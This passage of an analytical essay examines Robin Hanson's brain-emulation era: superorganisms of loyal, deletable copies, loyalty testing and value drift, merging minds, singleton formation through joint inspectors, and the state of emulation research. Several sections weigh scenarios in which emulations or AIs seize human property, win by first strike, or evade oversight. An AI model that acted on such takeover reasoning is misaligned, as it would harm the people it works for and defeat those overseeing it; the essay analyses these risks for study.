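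Chalmers thinks emulation would probably lead to something more intelligent, although he agrees that emulating brains more accurately would not alone produce smarter ones. People would have to modify the emulations, or study them until they understood thinking well enough to build something better. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from the same work, presents scanning a brain and enhancing the result as one way for humans to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological minds. He allows decades of calendar time for the step from human-level AI to something smarter, an estimate he calls conservative. Emulated researchers running at 1,000 times human speed would experience two decades as 20,000 years, so his argument is compatible with an era either far longer or much shorter than Hanson's.

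Today's artificial neural networks offer a partial comparison. Engineers can read every number in a trained network, copy it and rerun it, yet they can't explain most of what happens inside. That supports Hanson's view that complete access doesn't bring quick understanding. But engineers can still make these networks much more capable through further training. If emulated brains respond to training in the same way, their abilities and motives could change a great deal before anyone understands them well enough to redesign them.

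## Would copies combine into superorganisms, and how quickly?

Emulations might stop competing as individuals even if nobody redesigned their brains. A worker who accepts deletion can produce more than one who doesn't, and a lineage of such workers might drive others out of the market. In his Oxford talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) compared the resulting superorganisms to social insects and to the cells of a body. He gave neither a date nor a growth rate for them, so any estimate of how quickly they would form must rely on assumed figures.

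### What willing deletion makes possible

Like Salamon, Shulman proposes restarting emulations from a state saved at peak productivity. For each short task, managers would start a copy from that state, delete it when the task is finished and give the computer to a fresh copy. For a longer job, a copy would first learn what the job requires, and managers would then save its new state and start further copies from it. Shulman thinks this could raise productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

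Suppose an ordinary emulation works 12 hours of each subjective day and averages 70 per cent of its best output while working. Over the whole day it produces 35 per cent of its best, so a computer that runs only copies at their peak gets almost three times as much work done. Hanson gives a similar figure, a two- or threefold saving, for the short-lived copies he calls "spurs". But his spurs belong to ordinary clans, so a superorganism would have this advantage only over workers who refuse to use short-lived copies.

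An emulation that cares mainly about its own survival would rather escape than be a peak copy. Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would make them willing to be one. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that psychological continuity matters more than personal identity. On such a view, deleting a copy and restoring last night's saved state is no worse than forgetting a night out. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive a machine that destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer favoured the view that they die. People with a narrower idea of survival might still agree to deletion, as a soldier might agree to die for a country.

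Shulman concedes that the survey asked only about a person's future self, not about sibling copies already running. He adds that even someone who cares only about their own future copies has a reason to make them care about one another. If A makes copies B and C and values them equally, A does best when B and C value each other equally too. But copying alone won't make them do so, because B and C each start out caring about their own future, as A does. Changing that would take training or tweaks, and selection might also help. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions that artificial minds might live much like slaves, and that selection might favour those who like it.

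### Testing loyalty and freezing it

Every copy of a saved state starts with the same loyalties, so managers can test some copies before relying on others. In Shulman's scheme, they give some copies psychological tests, put them in staged situations, and observe the emulation software directly. Once satisfied, they fill every post with copies of the tested state. Experience might still change a copy's values, so each one works for a limited time before a fresh copy replaces it.

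One round of testing covers every copy of the state, so in large occupations testing adds little labour per copy. If testing takes a subjective year, about 8,800 hours, and a million copies then work for an hour each, it adds less than 1 per cent to the labour required. With only ten thousand copies, it adds 88 per cent.

Resetting also erases what a copy has learned. A copy that has spent a month getting to know a customer loses that knowledge unless its managers save the new state and test it again. The method therefore suits large, stable occupations better than small or fast-changing ones.

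### How quickly could one lineage displace the others?

When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a lineage with even a small advantage can outbid the others for computers, and emulations that live on their wages can no longer afford to run.

Suppose a lineage starts as 1 per cent of the population and reinvests its surplus in more copies. Each time the rest of the population doubles, the lineage's numbers multiply by 2.2, so it gains 10 per cent on the others. It reaches half the population when its numbers have grown 99 times as much as everyone else's:

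1.1^n = 99

n = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 48 doublings

If the lineage instead quadruples while the others double, it gets there in about 7.

| Gain on the others per doubling | Doublings from 1 per cent to half | Share after 12 doublings | Share after 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 48 | 3 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 25 | 8 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 11 | 57 per cent | 99 per cent |
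| 100 per cent | 7 | 98 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |

Hanson's year or two of monthly doubling amounts to 12 to 24 doublings. A lineage gaining 10 per cent each time would still be a small minority at the end, while one gaining 100 per cent would hold half the population after seven months. To reach half within 24 doublings, a lineage would need to gain about 21 per cent each time.

The starting share of superorganisms matters too. The whole population would come from a small number of scanned people. If a third of the first emulations belonged to superorganisms, a gain of 10 per cent would bring their share to half in about 7 doublings. A new lineage that began as one emulation in a million would need 145 doublings to reach half.

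How much faster a more productive lineage grows depends on how close wages are to the cost of hardware. The Bayesian Investor review of Hanson's book raises the question of whether he means wages would be 1 or 50 per cent above subsistence, and suggests he hints at 50. In his own chapter summaries, Hanson says only that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. The table shows the effect of producing 10 per cent more per computer, assuming each lineage's growth rate is proportional to what its members earn above their running costs.

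| Ordinary wage, as a multiple of running cost | Ordinary surplus | Surplus with 10 per cent more output | Doublings from 1 per cent to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1 per cent | 11 per cent | under 1 |
| 1.5 | 50 per cent | 65 per cent | 22 |
| 4 | 300 per cent | 340 per cent | 50 |

Factories couldn't build computers fast enough for the growth in the top row, but the lineage could outbid its rivals for machines already in use. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, describe an extreme version of this contest, in which every employer might choose the best worker in a profession if that worker agreed to unlimited copying and were just 0.1 per cent more effective than the next best. The pace would depend on how long leases and contracts last. If they lasted a calendar week, which is about 19 subjective years at 1,000 times human speed, one lineage could take over a profession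 within weeks.

Taking over the whole economy would be harder for a single lineage, because the one that wins in contract law may be mediocre at designing pumps. This is one reason to expect something like Hanson's thousand leading clans. Shulman's argument doesn't require a single winner. He expects superorganisms "of one sort or another" to dominate, and many clans could adopt the methods he describes at the same time.

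The outcome therefore depends mainly on who the competitors are. If they refuse to use short-lived copies, a superorganism with a two- or threefold productivity advantage could displace them within a few doublings. If they are clans that already use such copies, the superorganism's only advantage is its members' stronger loyalty. If that is worth 5 per cent per doubling, the superorganism would need 94 doublings to grow from a 1 per cent share to half, far more than Hanson's era contains.

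### Where courts can't help

Shared loyalty matters more when no court can enforce an agreement. If an improved worker copied itself freely, wages would soon fall to the cost of hardware, leaving little money to repay the research. Members of a superorganism could limit their numbers and charge a high price without a patent, because none of them would want to undercut the group. The profits would pay for further experiments. But limiting its numbers would also slow the lineage's spread, so its wealth would grow sooner than its share of the population.

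A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman thinks it might struggle to enforce the ban without emulated police, who might themselves need to form a superorganism to keep their values stable. The ban would also put the country at a disadvantage against countries without one. If two economies start out equal and one gains 10 per cent on the other with each doubling, it will be about three times as large after 12 doublings. If it grows twice as fast, it will be about 4,100 times as large by the time the slower economy has doubled 12 times. Shulman expects countries with bans to drop them or to come under the influence of the leading power, possibly by force.

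In his example of war, two powers could each destroy the other with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. People who care about their own survival would consider that a disaster. For a superorganism, these deaths would be no worse than everyday deletion, and it could replace the lost members as it built new hardware with the spoils of war. If its population doubled every month, it would recover in just over three months.

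The example is less convincing with three powers, because the attacker would be weakened for those months while facing an undamaged rival. Hanson also expects emulations to fear war's destruction even though they need not fear death. Restoring soldiers from saved states would not replace destroyed power stations. Still, a successful first strike would be the fastest way for a superorganism to take over, since it could succeed within days, while winning in a market might take dozens of doublings.

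### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that it requires shared values. He says that successful groups, both in nature and in human organisations, enforce loyalty on small scales but achieve much less of it on large ones. For example, the parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and a firm's employees share them more closely than a nation's citizens do.

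This pattern is weaker evidence about emulations than it seems, because no animal or firm has been able to restore its members from a tested file. But one reason Hanson gives for it would still apply. Parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and their values may change as they do. Finding and correcting those changes could take substantial resources, particularly if values aren't separate from the rest of the mind. Distance would make this harder for fast emulations, since one running at 1,000 times human speed would wait more than two subjective minutes for a reply from the other side of the world.

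Keeping everyone identical would avoid that drift but reduce innovation. If one central emulation allows only brief copies of itself, what the copies learn in different jobs may be hard to combine. The version that is best on average may also be much worse at each job than a specialist. If specialists produce 20 per cent more than the all-rounder, a group of identical all-rounders whose loyalty raised their output by 10 per cent would still produce about 8 per cent less than the specialists. Shulman's scheme allows a different saved state for each job, which would recover much of the loss, but the group would then have to test every state for loyalty.

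Hanson also doubts that testing could produce much more loyalty without side effects. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to work in loyal teams, so he expects that making minds even more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

His strongest point is that contracts could secure most of the same economic gains. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. The copy would remember agreeing. Employers would have to select people who accept such terms peacefully, but that is a much weaker requirement than devotion to a group. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them. Extending those rights to dealings within a clan would add little cost.

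Contracts work well for hiring a copy for an hour, because a court can order the copy's deletion if it refuses to shut down when the hour is up. They are much less effective in a war or in a dispute between governments that recognise no common court. Hanson's reply therefore weakens the case that superorganisms would win in the market more than the case that they would win a conflict between states.

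### A difference of size or of kind?

Hanson treats his dispute with Shulman as one about size. He says Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's, and he sees no reason for loyalty to spread far beyond groups of copies that share the same intensive training. Yet he expects some groups to be very large, and writes in his chapter summaries that the trend over past eras suggests groups of about a trillion. The clans of copies he describes would act as units in finance, legal liability, politics and wage negotiations, and their members would trust one another more than identical twins do today.

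Shulman defines a superorganism by its members' willingness to sacrifice themselves, so a group of fifty could qualify while a clan of a billion might not. In Hanson's scenario, a spur, or short-lived copy, accepts ending because it sees its life as something its longer-lived self will not remember. A member of a superorganism would accept deletion to advance the group's aims, even if no copy kept the benefit.

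Hanson's clans also have to work to stay united by keeping their members from arguing or competing with one another. Society has to guard against clan members who favour their relatives. An emulation in such a clan still has its own interests, so the clan has to offer it acceptable terms, whereas a superorganism would not need to bargain with its members.

For most workers the difference might be small. A spur that lives for an hour has no career, saves no money and never changes employer, so its clan makes almost every important decision for it before it exists. A commenter in the forum thread *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* accuses Hanson of "Individualism Bias". The criticism is partly fair for spurs, but less so for long-lived originals, who still choose which copies to make and on what terms.

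If those originals gradually became more willing to give up their own interests, clans could turn into superorganisms without one lineage displacing another. That would require cultural change or selection within each clan, and 100 subjective years of either would pass in about five weeks at 1,000 times human speed. Historians might be unable to date the point at which individuals stopped making the decisions.

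### Merging minds

Members of Shulman's superorganisms have separate minds, however closely their aims agree. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea of a single, titanic mind that consolidates all cognition. Their objection therefore doesn't count against Shulman's superorganisms. It applies more directly to proposals to merge minds.

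Sotala and Valpola describe how two emulations might merge. If one computer runs emulations of two people, Albert and Bob, an engineer could connect a neuron in Albert's brain to one in Bob's. In software, this might be no different from adding a connection within Albert's own brain. The two minds wouldn't unify immediately, because each area of the brain would have to learn what the new signals meant. For an artificial extension attached to a living brain, Sotala and Valpola expect integration to take at least days and more likely months or years. Two emulations that needed two subjective years to merge could finish in under 18 hours if they ran at 1,000 times human speed.

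One argument that separate brain tissue can form one mind is that the two halves of the brain act as independent minds when surgeons cut the connections between them. But those halves grew up together, while two adults have stored their memories in different patterns. Recently separated copies of one person would be much easier to merge than two different adults. Merging them could also answer Hanson's complaint that copies can't combine what they learn in different jobs.

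Minds might have good reasons not to merge. Sotala and Valpola imagine two communists who merge, study communism further and find that one wants to promote Leninism and the other Maoism. An enemy could create a flawed mind to join a group and damage it. Merging would also expose private memories and other people's secrets, and nobody knows whether merged minds could safely separate.

Competition might overcome this reluctance. *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, a 2009 mailing-list post, argues that societies process information, so emulations would gain from linking their brains directly instead of relying on speech. Merging could also make alliances more secure. If a mind that wanted to promote Finland's economic interests merged with one that wanted to promote Sweden's, the merged mind could pursue both aims, and neither partner could later betray the other. Sotala and Valpola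 expect selection to favour minds that are comfortable losing their separate identities, if merging gives them an advantage. In the extreme case, groups would share almost all their memories and differ only in their goals.

Merging could end the era more clearly than loyalty would, because a mind made from many people would soon be unlike any human mind. How soon merging could happen depends on how much engineers must first understand about the brain. Hanson expects only that emulations could read one another's minds shallowly, by putting matching brain areas into matching states. If deeper connections require engineers to work out how the brain's parts interact, merging would come no sooner than redesign, but if trial and error on sibling copies is enough, the first merged workers could appear within weeks.

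### From joint inspectors to a singleton

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers superorganisms and economies of scale as one way a world of competing powers might become a singleton, and unification by treaty as another. Large organisations today lose some of the benefits of size because they have to supervise people with aims of their own. A workforce with shared aims would need less supervision and could keep growing. But if a superorganism had to become a singleton by outgrowing everyone else, it would take a long time, as it would for any other lineage.

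Shulman describes how a government could fill its army, civil service and police with copies of one emulation, saved in a tested state, and replace each copy before its values drifted. It could even assign one copy to watch each resident. None of this would require one superorganism to defeat the others. Hanson likewise thinks strong rulers would be more feasible among emulations, since leaders could run faster than their subjects and put short-lived copies of themselves in positions of trust.

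Two such governments might want to restrict dangerous technologies but distrust each other. Shulman suggests joint inspection teams containing a copy from each ruling lineage. An open-source program would protect the team from tampering, and all its members would see the same sensor feeds. Each member could independently alert the outside world to a violation. Messages would be short and public, so that nobody could hide a code in them. After each inspection, the members would return to their saved states and keep no military secrets, so countries could admit them without helping a future attack. Adding more governments and more teams could eventually produce a singleton.

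The number of inspectors needed depends on how closely they watch residents. If each team has one inspector from each of ten lineages and covers 1,000 residents, inspectors equal 1 per cent of the population they watch. If every resident had a full team, inspectors would outnumber residents ten to one. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could regulate copying, but thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage.

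Negotiators could reach a treaty much faster than a superorganism could outgrow its rivals. At 1,000 times human speed, they could spend a subjective year on the terms in about nine hours. Inspectors would take longer to visit data centres, search for hidden computers and check that the monitoring hardware ran the published program. If governments already had staff they trusted, a few months seems possible, well within Hanson's year or two. If they had to build the inspection system after a crisis began, competition might reshape the population first.

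Shulman thinks emulations would plausibly try to form a singleton, because in unrestrained competition every lineage has to keep taking risks with its own software. A singleton could be a dictatorship run by one lineage or an elected world government with billions of different citizens. The emulation era would continue under an elected government, which would have the power to decide whether superorganisms could spread beyond its own inspectors.

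## What could prolong the era or cut it short?

An emulation era could last longer than the year or two Hanson suggests if governments restricted copying, research or changes to minds. A war or revolution could also end it early, before anyone had built a better kind of mind.

### Limits on copying and research

In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, Hanson and Hughes (2007) disagree about how far governments could control an emulation economy. James Hughes, a bioethicist, would want strong regulation if the economy began doubling every couple of weeks. He suggests limiting reproduction, capping working hours and outlawing drugs or chips that make workers loyal.

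Hanson answers with an example in which an emulation's hardware costs $1 a year and the law sets its wage at $100. An emulation that needs 10,000 workers would pay $1 million a year if it obeyed the law. If it secretly made 10,000 copies of itself, it would pay $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies wouldn't complain. To prevent this, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an emulation efficiently. They would also have to close any "free wage zones" abroad, so Hanson concludes that the limits would require global governance. Hughes agrees, but he expects surveillance to get cheaper, much as automatic cameras make speed limits cheaper to enforce.

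Cheaper surveillance would help more against illegal businesses than against illegal research, because illegal copying matters only if it is widespread, while a single successful laboratory could end the era. A hidden team of 100 AI researchers running at 1,000 times human speed would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a calendar year, but would use only as much hardware as 100,000 emulations at human speed. In an economy with enough computers for a trillion human-speed emulations, that is one ten-millionth of the total.

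National limits would also have to withstand the competition that Shulman thinks would undermine a ban on superorganisms. If a rival economy doubled every two weeks while a regulated one of the same size stood still, the rival would be ten times as large in under seven weeks. Competition would put strong pressure on countries to drop limits on copying, which reduce output at once, but less pressure to drop bans on research. Hanson expects growth among emulations to depend less on innovation than it does today, and more on adding workers and machines, so a country that banned AI research might keep pace with its rivals until the research succeeded in one of them.

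A speed limit might cost even less, because slow emulations do as much work for the money as fast ones. Governments might also want a limit for other reasons, since Hanson lists overly fast emulations among the likely market failures of his scenario. If the era's end depended on long chains of thought, a worldwide limit of 100 times human speed instead of 1,000 could make the era last up to ten times as long. But a country that broke the limit could out-think the others in a crisis.

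### Would a freeze prolong the era?

Salamon's "stable cessation of research" would need an authority that could stop research everywhere, such as a singleton. The era would then last as long as the halt did, provided recognisably human emulations still did most of the work. This would be true even under what Shulman calls an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism", because a society of emulations under a dictator would still be a human society, as the dictatorships of the last century were. If the ruler's own tested copies also took over most ordinary jobs, a superorganism would have replaced individuals and the era would be over.

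The era could arguably continue through the freeze, because the same people would still be doing the same jobs the day after it began. Growth could continue too, since factories could go on making computers of existing designs. Someone who thinks of the era as a time of fierce competition and rapid growth might still say that the freeze ended it.

At 1,000 times human speed, a freeze of ten calendar years would last 10,000 subjective years, about twice as long as writing has existed. A ruler could cut that to ten subjective years by slowing everyone to human speed. In the Overcoming Bias post *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson says that even trying to prove that later generations could never adopt values their elders disliked would take "strong and strict controls and regimentation". He thinks it would be easier for older generations to pay younger ones, by contract, to preserve specific loyalties.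 Shulman's officials, restored from saved states, would avoid some of this drift in values, but the people they governed would still change.

### Risks that recur each generation

Fast emulations would live through a great deal of history in a short time, so small risks could add up quickly by the calendar. Caplan uses this point on Econlib against Hanson's hope that humans could live as the comfortable retirees of an emulation economy. He supposes that each generation of emulations has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property. If the chance is p in every generation and the generations are independent, the chance that it happens within n generations is:

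1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.5 per cent and n is 100, the result is 39 per cent, which matches Caplan's figure of about 40 per cent for one calendar year.

A hundred generations in a year is a high count, because each would last only ten subjective years at 1,000 times human speed. The table uses Caplan's 0.5 per cent but changes the length of a generation.

| Subjective length of a generation | Generations in a calendar year | Chance within one year | Chance within two years |
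|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 39 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 25 years | 40 | 18 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 100 years | 10 | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 200 years | 5 | 2.5 per cent | 5 per cent |

*Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016) describes careers of perhaps a century or two, which are closest to the bottom rows. However, more can go wrong in a longer generation, so stating the risk per subjective century is clearer. A risk of 5 per cent per subjective century gives a risk of 40 per cent per calendar year, and a risk of 1 per cent gives just under 10 per cent.

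Caplan's formula also assumes that one generation's behaviour has no bearing on the next. Suppose instead that the emulations' institutions have a 90 per cent chance of being completely safe and a 10 per cent chance of carrying a 5 per cent risk in each generation. The first generation's risk is still 0.5 per cent on average, but the risk over 100 generations is only about 10 per cent, because safe institutions stay safe. Generations of emulations might resemble one another more than human generations do, since clans could keep starting young copies of the same people. Each peaceful generation would then be some evidence that the next would be peaceful too.

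The risk might also change over time. In another post on Econlib, Caplan expects it to rise, because within a few generations emulations would have their own identity and social network and would vastly outnumber the humans who owned most of the wealth. If the risk per generation rose steadily from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent over 100 generations, the cumulative risk would be 63 per cent. But Hanson expects humans' share of wealth to fall as the economy grows, so the gain from robbing them would shrink relative to everything else emulations owned.

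Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what might follow the era. He didn't dispute the arithmetic or propose a risk of his own. Caplan thinks the danger applies only if emulations are psychologically like ordinary humans. He expects employers to copy very docile people, whose emulations would pose no serious threat.

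### Why emulations might respect human property

In his 1994 essay, Hanson argues that short people don't revolt and kill all the tall ones because the blond people might be next, and because many short people have tall friends. In the Overcoming Bias post *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he adds that organising such an attack is expensive, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. Each success makes the next attack easier to organise, which gives everyone else a reason to object to the first. If the victims are well integrated into society, they will hear of the plan early, retaliate and suggest someone else to rob.

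Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that this protection doesn't depend on the owners being useful, because robbing people who live entirely on their investments would still weaken the property rights that AIs themselves relied on. This argument matters for humans who would produce almost nothing. The simple test in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* compares the value of the property, minus the cost of stealing it, with what its owner would produce. By that test, only the cost of theft would protect these humans.

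Hanson's argument is weakest on how humans and emulations would integrate. He says violence is more common between groups that live apart, yet he also expects emulation cities to be inhospitable to humans, who would live elsewhere. Conversation would also be difficult. If a human took a minute to reply, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would wait almost 17 subjective hours. The two groups would have to be linked mainly by shared courts and banks and by retired emulations, who run slowly and would be vulnerable in similar ways to humans.

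The law would also have to protect emulations. Hanson warned in 1994 that treating them as property might be especially unwise. *AI Rights for Human Safety* uses formal models to make a similar case about AI. In these models, when AIs have no legal rights, humans and AIs are each better off destroying or disempowering the other. The paper argues that giving AIs rights to own property, make contracts and sue would give both sides a reason to keep trading.

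Even if emulations took everything humans owned, the era would continue, because emulations would still do the world's work. Caplan's 40 per cent forecast is therefore more about human welfare than about how long the era lasts. A conflict would end the era only if it destroyed the emulations' own economy.

### War between cities

Hanson thinks wars and revolutions among emulations are probably the main long-run risk to humans and nature. He expects emulations to be poor, which would encourage war, but also old, which would discourage it. Because they would live in a few very large cities, he expects fewer small wars but more big ones. That concentration would also make the economy easier to destroy.

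Emulations' high speed would give them more time to stop some wars. If a missile took half an hour to reach its target, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have about three subjective weeks to negotiate or send copies of themselves elsewhere. An attack on their computers might give no such warning. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, but is more likely to destabilise human geopolitics if computing time is easy to steal. A thief who seized a rival's computers could immediately fill them with loyal copies, without building any factories.

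A war that fell short of total collapse could prolong the era. Suppose it destroyed 99.9 per cent of the economy but left the survivors with saved copies of workers and a workable mix of factories and power stations. Recovery would take ten doublings, or ten months at Hanson's pace. War could end the era only if it destroyed the survivors' ability to make computers or left them too divided to rebuild.

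### The energy ceiling

Physical limits could stop the economy growing even if nobody fought. The world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts, or roughly 20. Sunlight averages 342 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere, as Missouri S&T's *Basics of Solar Energy* explains, which comes to about 174,000 terawatts over the whole Earth. The gap is about thirteen doublings:

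log₂(174,000 ÷ 20) ≈ 13.1

If the economy doubled every month and its energy use per unit of output stayed the same, it would need all that sunlight in just over a year. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and practical limits would be lower. The table applies the same calculation to sunlight at the surface, which averages 168 watts per square metre, and to solar panels that turn a fifth of it into electricity.

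| Ceiling | Terawatts | Doublings from 20 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| All sunlight at the top of the atmosphere | 174,000 | 13.1 |
| Sunlight at the surface | 86,000 | 12.1 |
| Panels over the whole surface | 17,000 | 9.7 |
| Panels over all land | 5,000 | 8.0 |

An era of seven to ten doublings, like past eras, would therefore approach or exceed the practical limits. Nuclear power wouldn't depend on sunlight, but using it on this scale would warm the planet with waste heat.

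Running emulations could use a lot of energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If emulation hardware were only as efficient as a brain, a trillion emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would need 20,000 terawatts, more than a tenth of all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

More efficient hardware would raise the ceiling on output. Each halving of the energy used per unit of output makes room for one more doubling, so a thousandfold saving would allow about ten. Hanson expects emulations to use reversible computers, which avoid much of the heat that ordinary chips lose when they erase data, and to need much less energy than brains running at the same speed. Reversible computers lose less energy on each operation when they run slowly. If the loss is proportional to speed, twice as many emulations at half the speed can do the same work with half the power. But more efficient computers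 wouldn't reduce the energy needed for other things, such as making steel. If a quarter of all energy went to uses that nobody could make more efficient, even cutting all other energy use to zero would add only two doublings.

Expansion into space would raise the limit much further. The Sun's total output is about two billion times what reaches the Earth, which allows another 31 doublings. A reader commenting on *Caplan on Age of Em* estimates that an economy doubling monthly could surround the Sun with thin solar cells in about two years. Hanson expects slow travel to discourage fast emulations from going into space. They could switch themselves off for the journey, but investors would still have to wait. With monthly doubling, money invested in a seven-month trip to Mars would have to grow 128-fold to match what it could earn on Earth. That obstacle would shrink as growth on Earth slowed,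 so emulations might turn to space just as they ran short of energy.

Reaching the ceiling would not necessarily end the era, because emulations could keep working in an economy that had stopped growing. If the era's end depended on economic growth, slower growth would postpone it. Suppose output had to double 20 times before non-emulation AI could be developed, and the energy supply stopped growing after 13 doublings. If efficiency gains then doubled output every two years, the last seven doublings would take 14 years. If AI research depended mainly on thinking, the ceiling would delay it much less.

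A longer era would also leave more time for war. At 1,000 times human speed, 14 calendar years contain 140 subjective centuries, and a 5 per cent risk of collapse per subjective century would make collapse almost certain. If an energy shortage slowed typical emulations to 100 times human speed, the same 14 years would contain only 14 such centuries, and the chance of collapse would be about 51 per cent.

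## Would there be an emulation era at all if other AI comes first?

Every estimate so far assumes that emulations arrive before non-emulation AI can do all human work. The order matters because an emulation era is, by definition, a time when emulations do most of the world's work. At most, it lasts for

date when non-emulation AI takes over most work − date when emulations take over most work

There would be no emulation era if AI took over most of the world's work first. For example, if AI already did 60 per cent of that work when emulations became cheap, and kept those jobs, emulations could do no more than 40 per cent.

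### From a wiring map to a working brain

Sandberg and Bostrom described the technical steps towards whole-brain emulation in a 2008 roadmap. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then. Neuroscientists can now collect roughly 100 times as much data per second from living brains. Tracing one neuron and its connections cost about $16,500 for a tiny worm in the 1980s, but about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The field is still small, with fewer than 500 people working directly on emulation.

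In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium completed a connectome, or wiring diagram, of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections, according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that the MICrONS project has recorded activity and traced wiring in one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, but that proofreaders are still correcting the tracing. A whole mouse brain would fill about 500 such cubes and a human brain about 1.2 million.

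A working emulation requires much more than a wiring diagram. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, but forty years later nobody has emulated it faithfully. An electron microscope shows where neurons touch, but very little of the chemistry that determines how strongly one affects another. Engineers have to estimate those strengths, and how each neuron responds to its inputs, from recordings of living brains.

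Such recordings are scarce. The best recordings of the worm cover about half its neurons for a few minutes. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons 20 times a second. Recording all 86 billion human neurons 200 times a second, the rate Schons uses, would produce 860,000 times as much data. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of large brains to remain patchy for the foreseeable future. If so, researchers would have to infer what each neuron does from its structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

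Another gap is learning, since most brain models keep the strength of every connection fixed, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a forum memo written with help from an AI model. An emulation like that couldn't form new memories, and the memo estimates that it might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes, while even Hanson's short-lived copies would often need to last about an hour. The rules for how connections change also seem easy to get wrong, since a tiny genetic difference in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person after years of taking a drug.

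A rough emulation probably wouldn't be good enough to start the era. Calum Chace, who reviewed Hanson's book, expected engineers to produce a series of rough approximations of a person before an exact copy. Hanson agreed in the Overcoming Bias post *Chace on Age of Em*, but pointed out that people on recreational drugs are very good emulations of their normal selves and are still much less valuable in most jobs. The first human emulation could therefore come years before the first one worth employing.

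### The claim of an uploaded fly

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks, grooms itself and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the software converts events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, into activity in the matching sensory neurons every 15 milliseconds. It then runs a simplified model of the fly's roughly 140,000 brain neurons and reads the activity of a few that carry commands to the body. A simulated body carries out the commands, and its movement changes what the fly senses next.

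However, the simulated body already had controllers for walking and grooming, so the brain model only had to switch between them. Preserving Hope argues that a simple script telling the fly to groom when dusty, feed when it touches sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Eon itself says that vision hardly affects the fly's behaviour, that learning and hormones are largely missing, and that its engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand.

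Independent researchers rejected Eon's claim that it had uploaded a fly. In *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), the Harvard neurobiologist Alexander Bates says Eon should have used clear measures to compare the fly's behaviour with real data. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University says the company was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon and president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, who also advises Eon, reposted that comment, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*.

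The maps have continued to improve. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* describes a newer map of a male fly with over 166,000 neurons. It includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, the nerve cord, which Eon's model lacked. Programmers soon connected the map to video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and reported that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. In one, the virtual fly could play one music track but failed on others. As of autumn 2026, nobody has shown a faithful emulation of any animal.

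### When could a human emulation arrive, and at what price?

Schons, who led the 2025 report, thinks an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could be three to eight years away. If that works, his optimistic dates are the 2030s for a mouse, at about a billion dollars, and the late 2040s for a human, at tens of billions. He says the human date could be 20 to 50 years later. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also estimates a few decades, but one of the institute's scientists worked on the report, so the two estimates aren't independent.

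Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not reproduce any particular person. Employers in Hanson's scenario want copies of particular skilled workers, which would be harder to make.

The first emulations would also be very expensive. The memo's central estimate is that running one at human speed would take 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $40,000 an hour. Under the memo's forecast for the world's AI chips at the end of 2027, all of them together could run only about 5,000 emulations. If computing prices halved every two years, the cost would fall to about $40 an hour in twenty years, close to Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation. Emulations could then find work soon after they became possible. If prices fell much more slowly, employers would keep hiring humans for decades after that.

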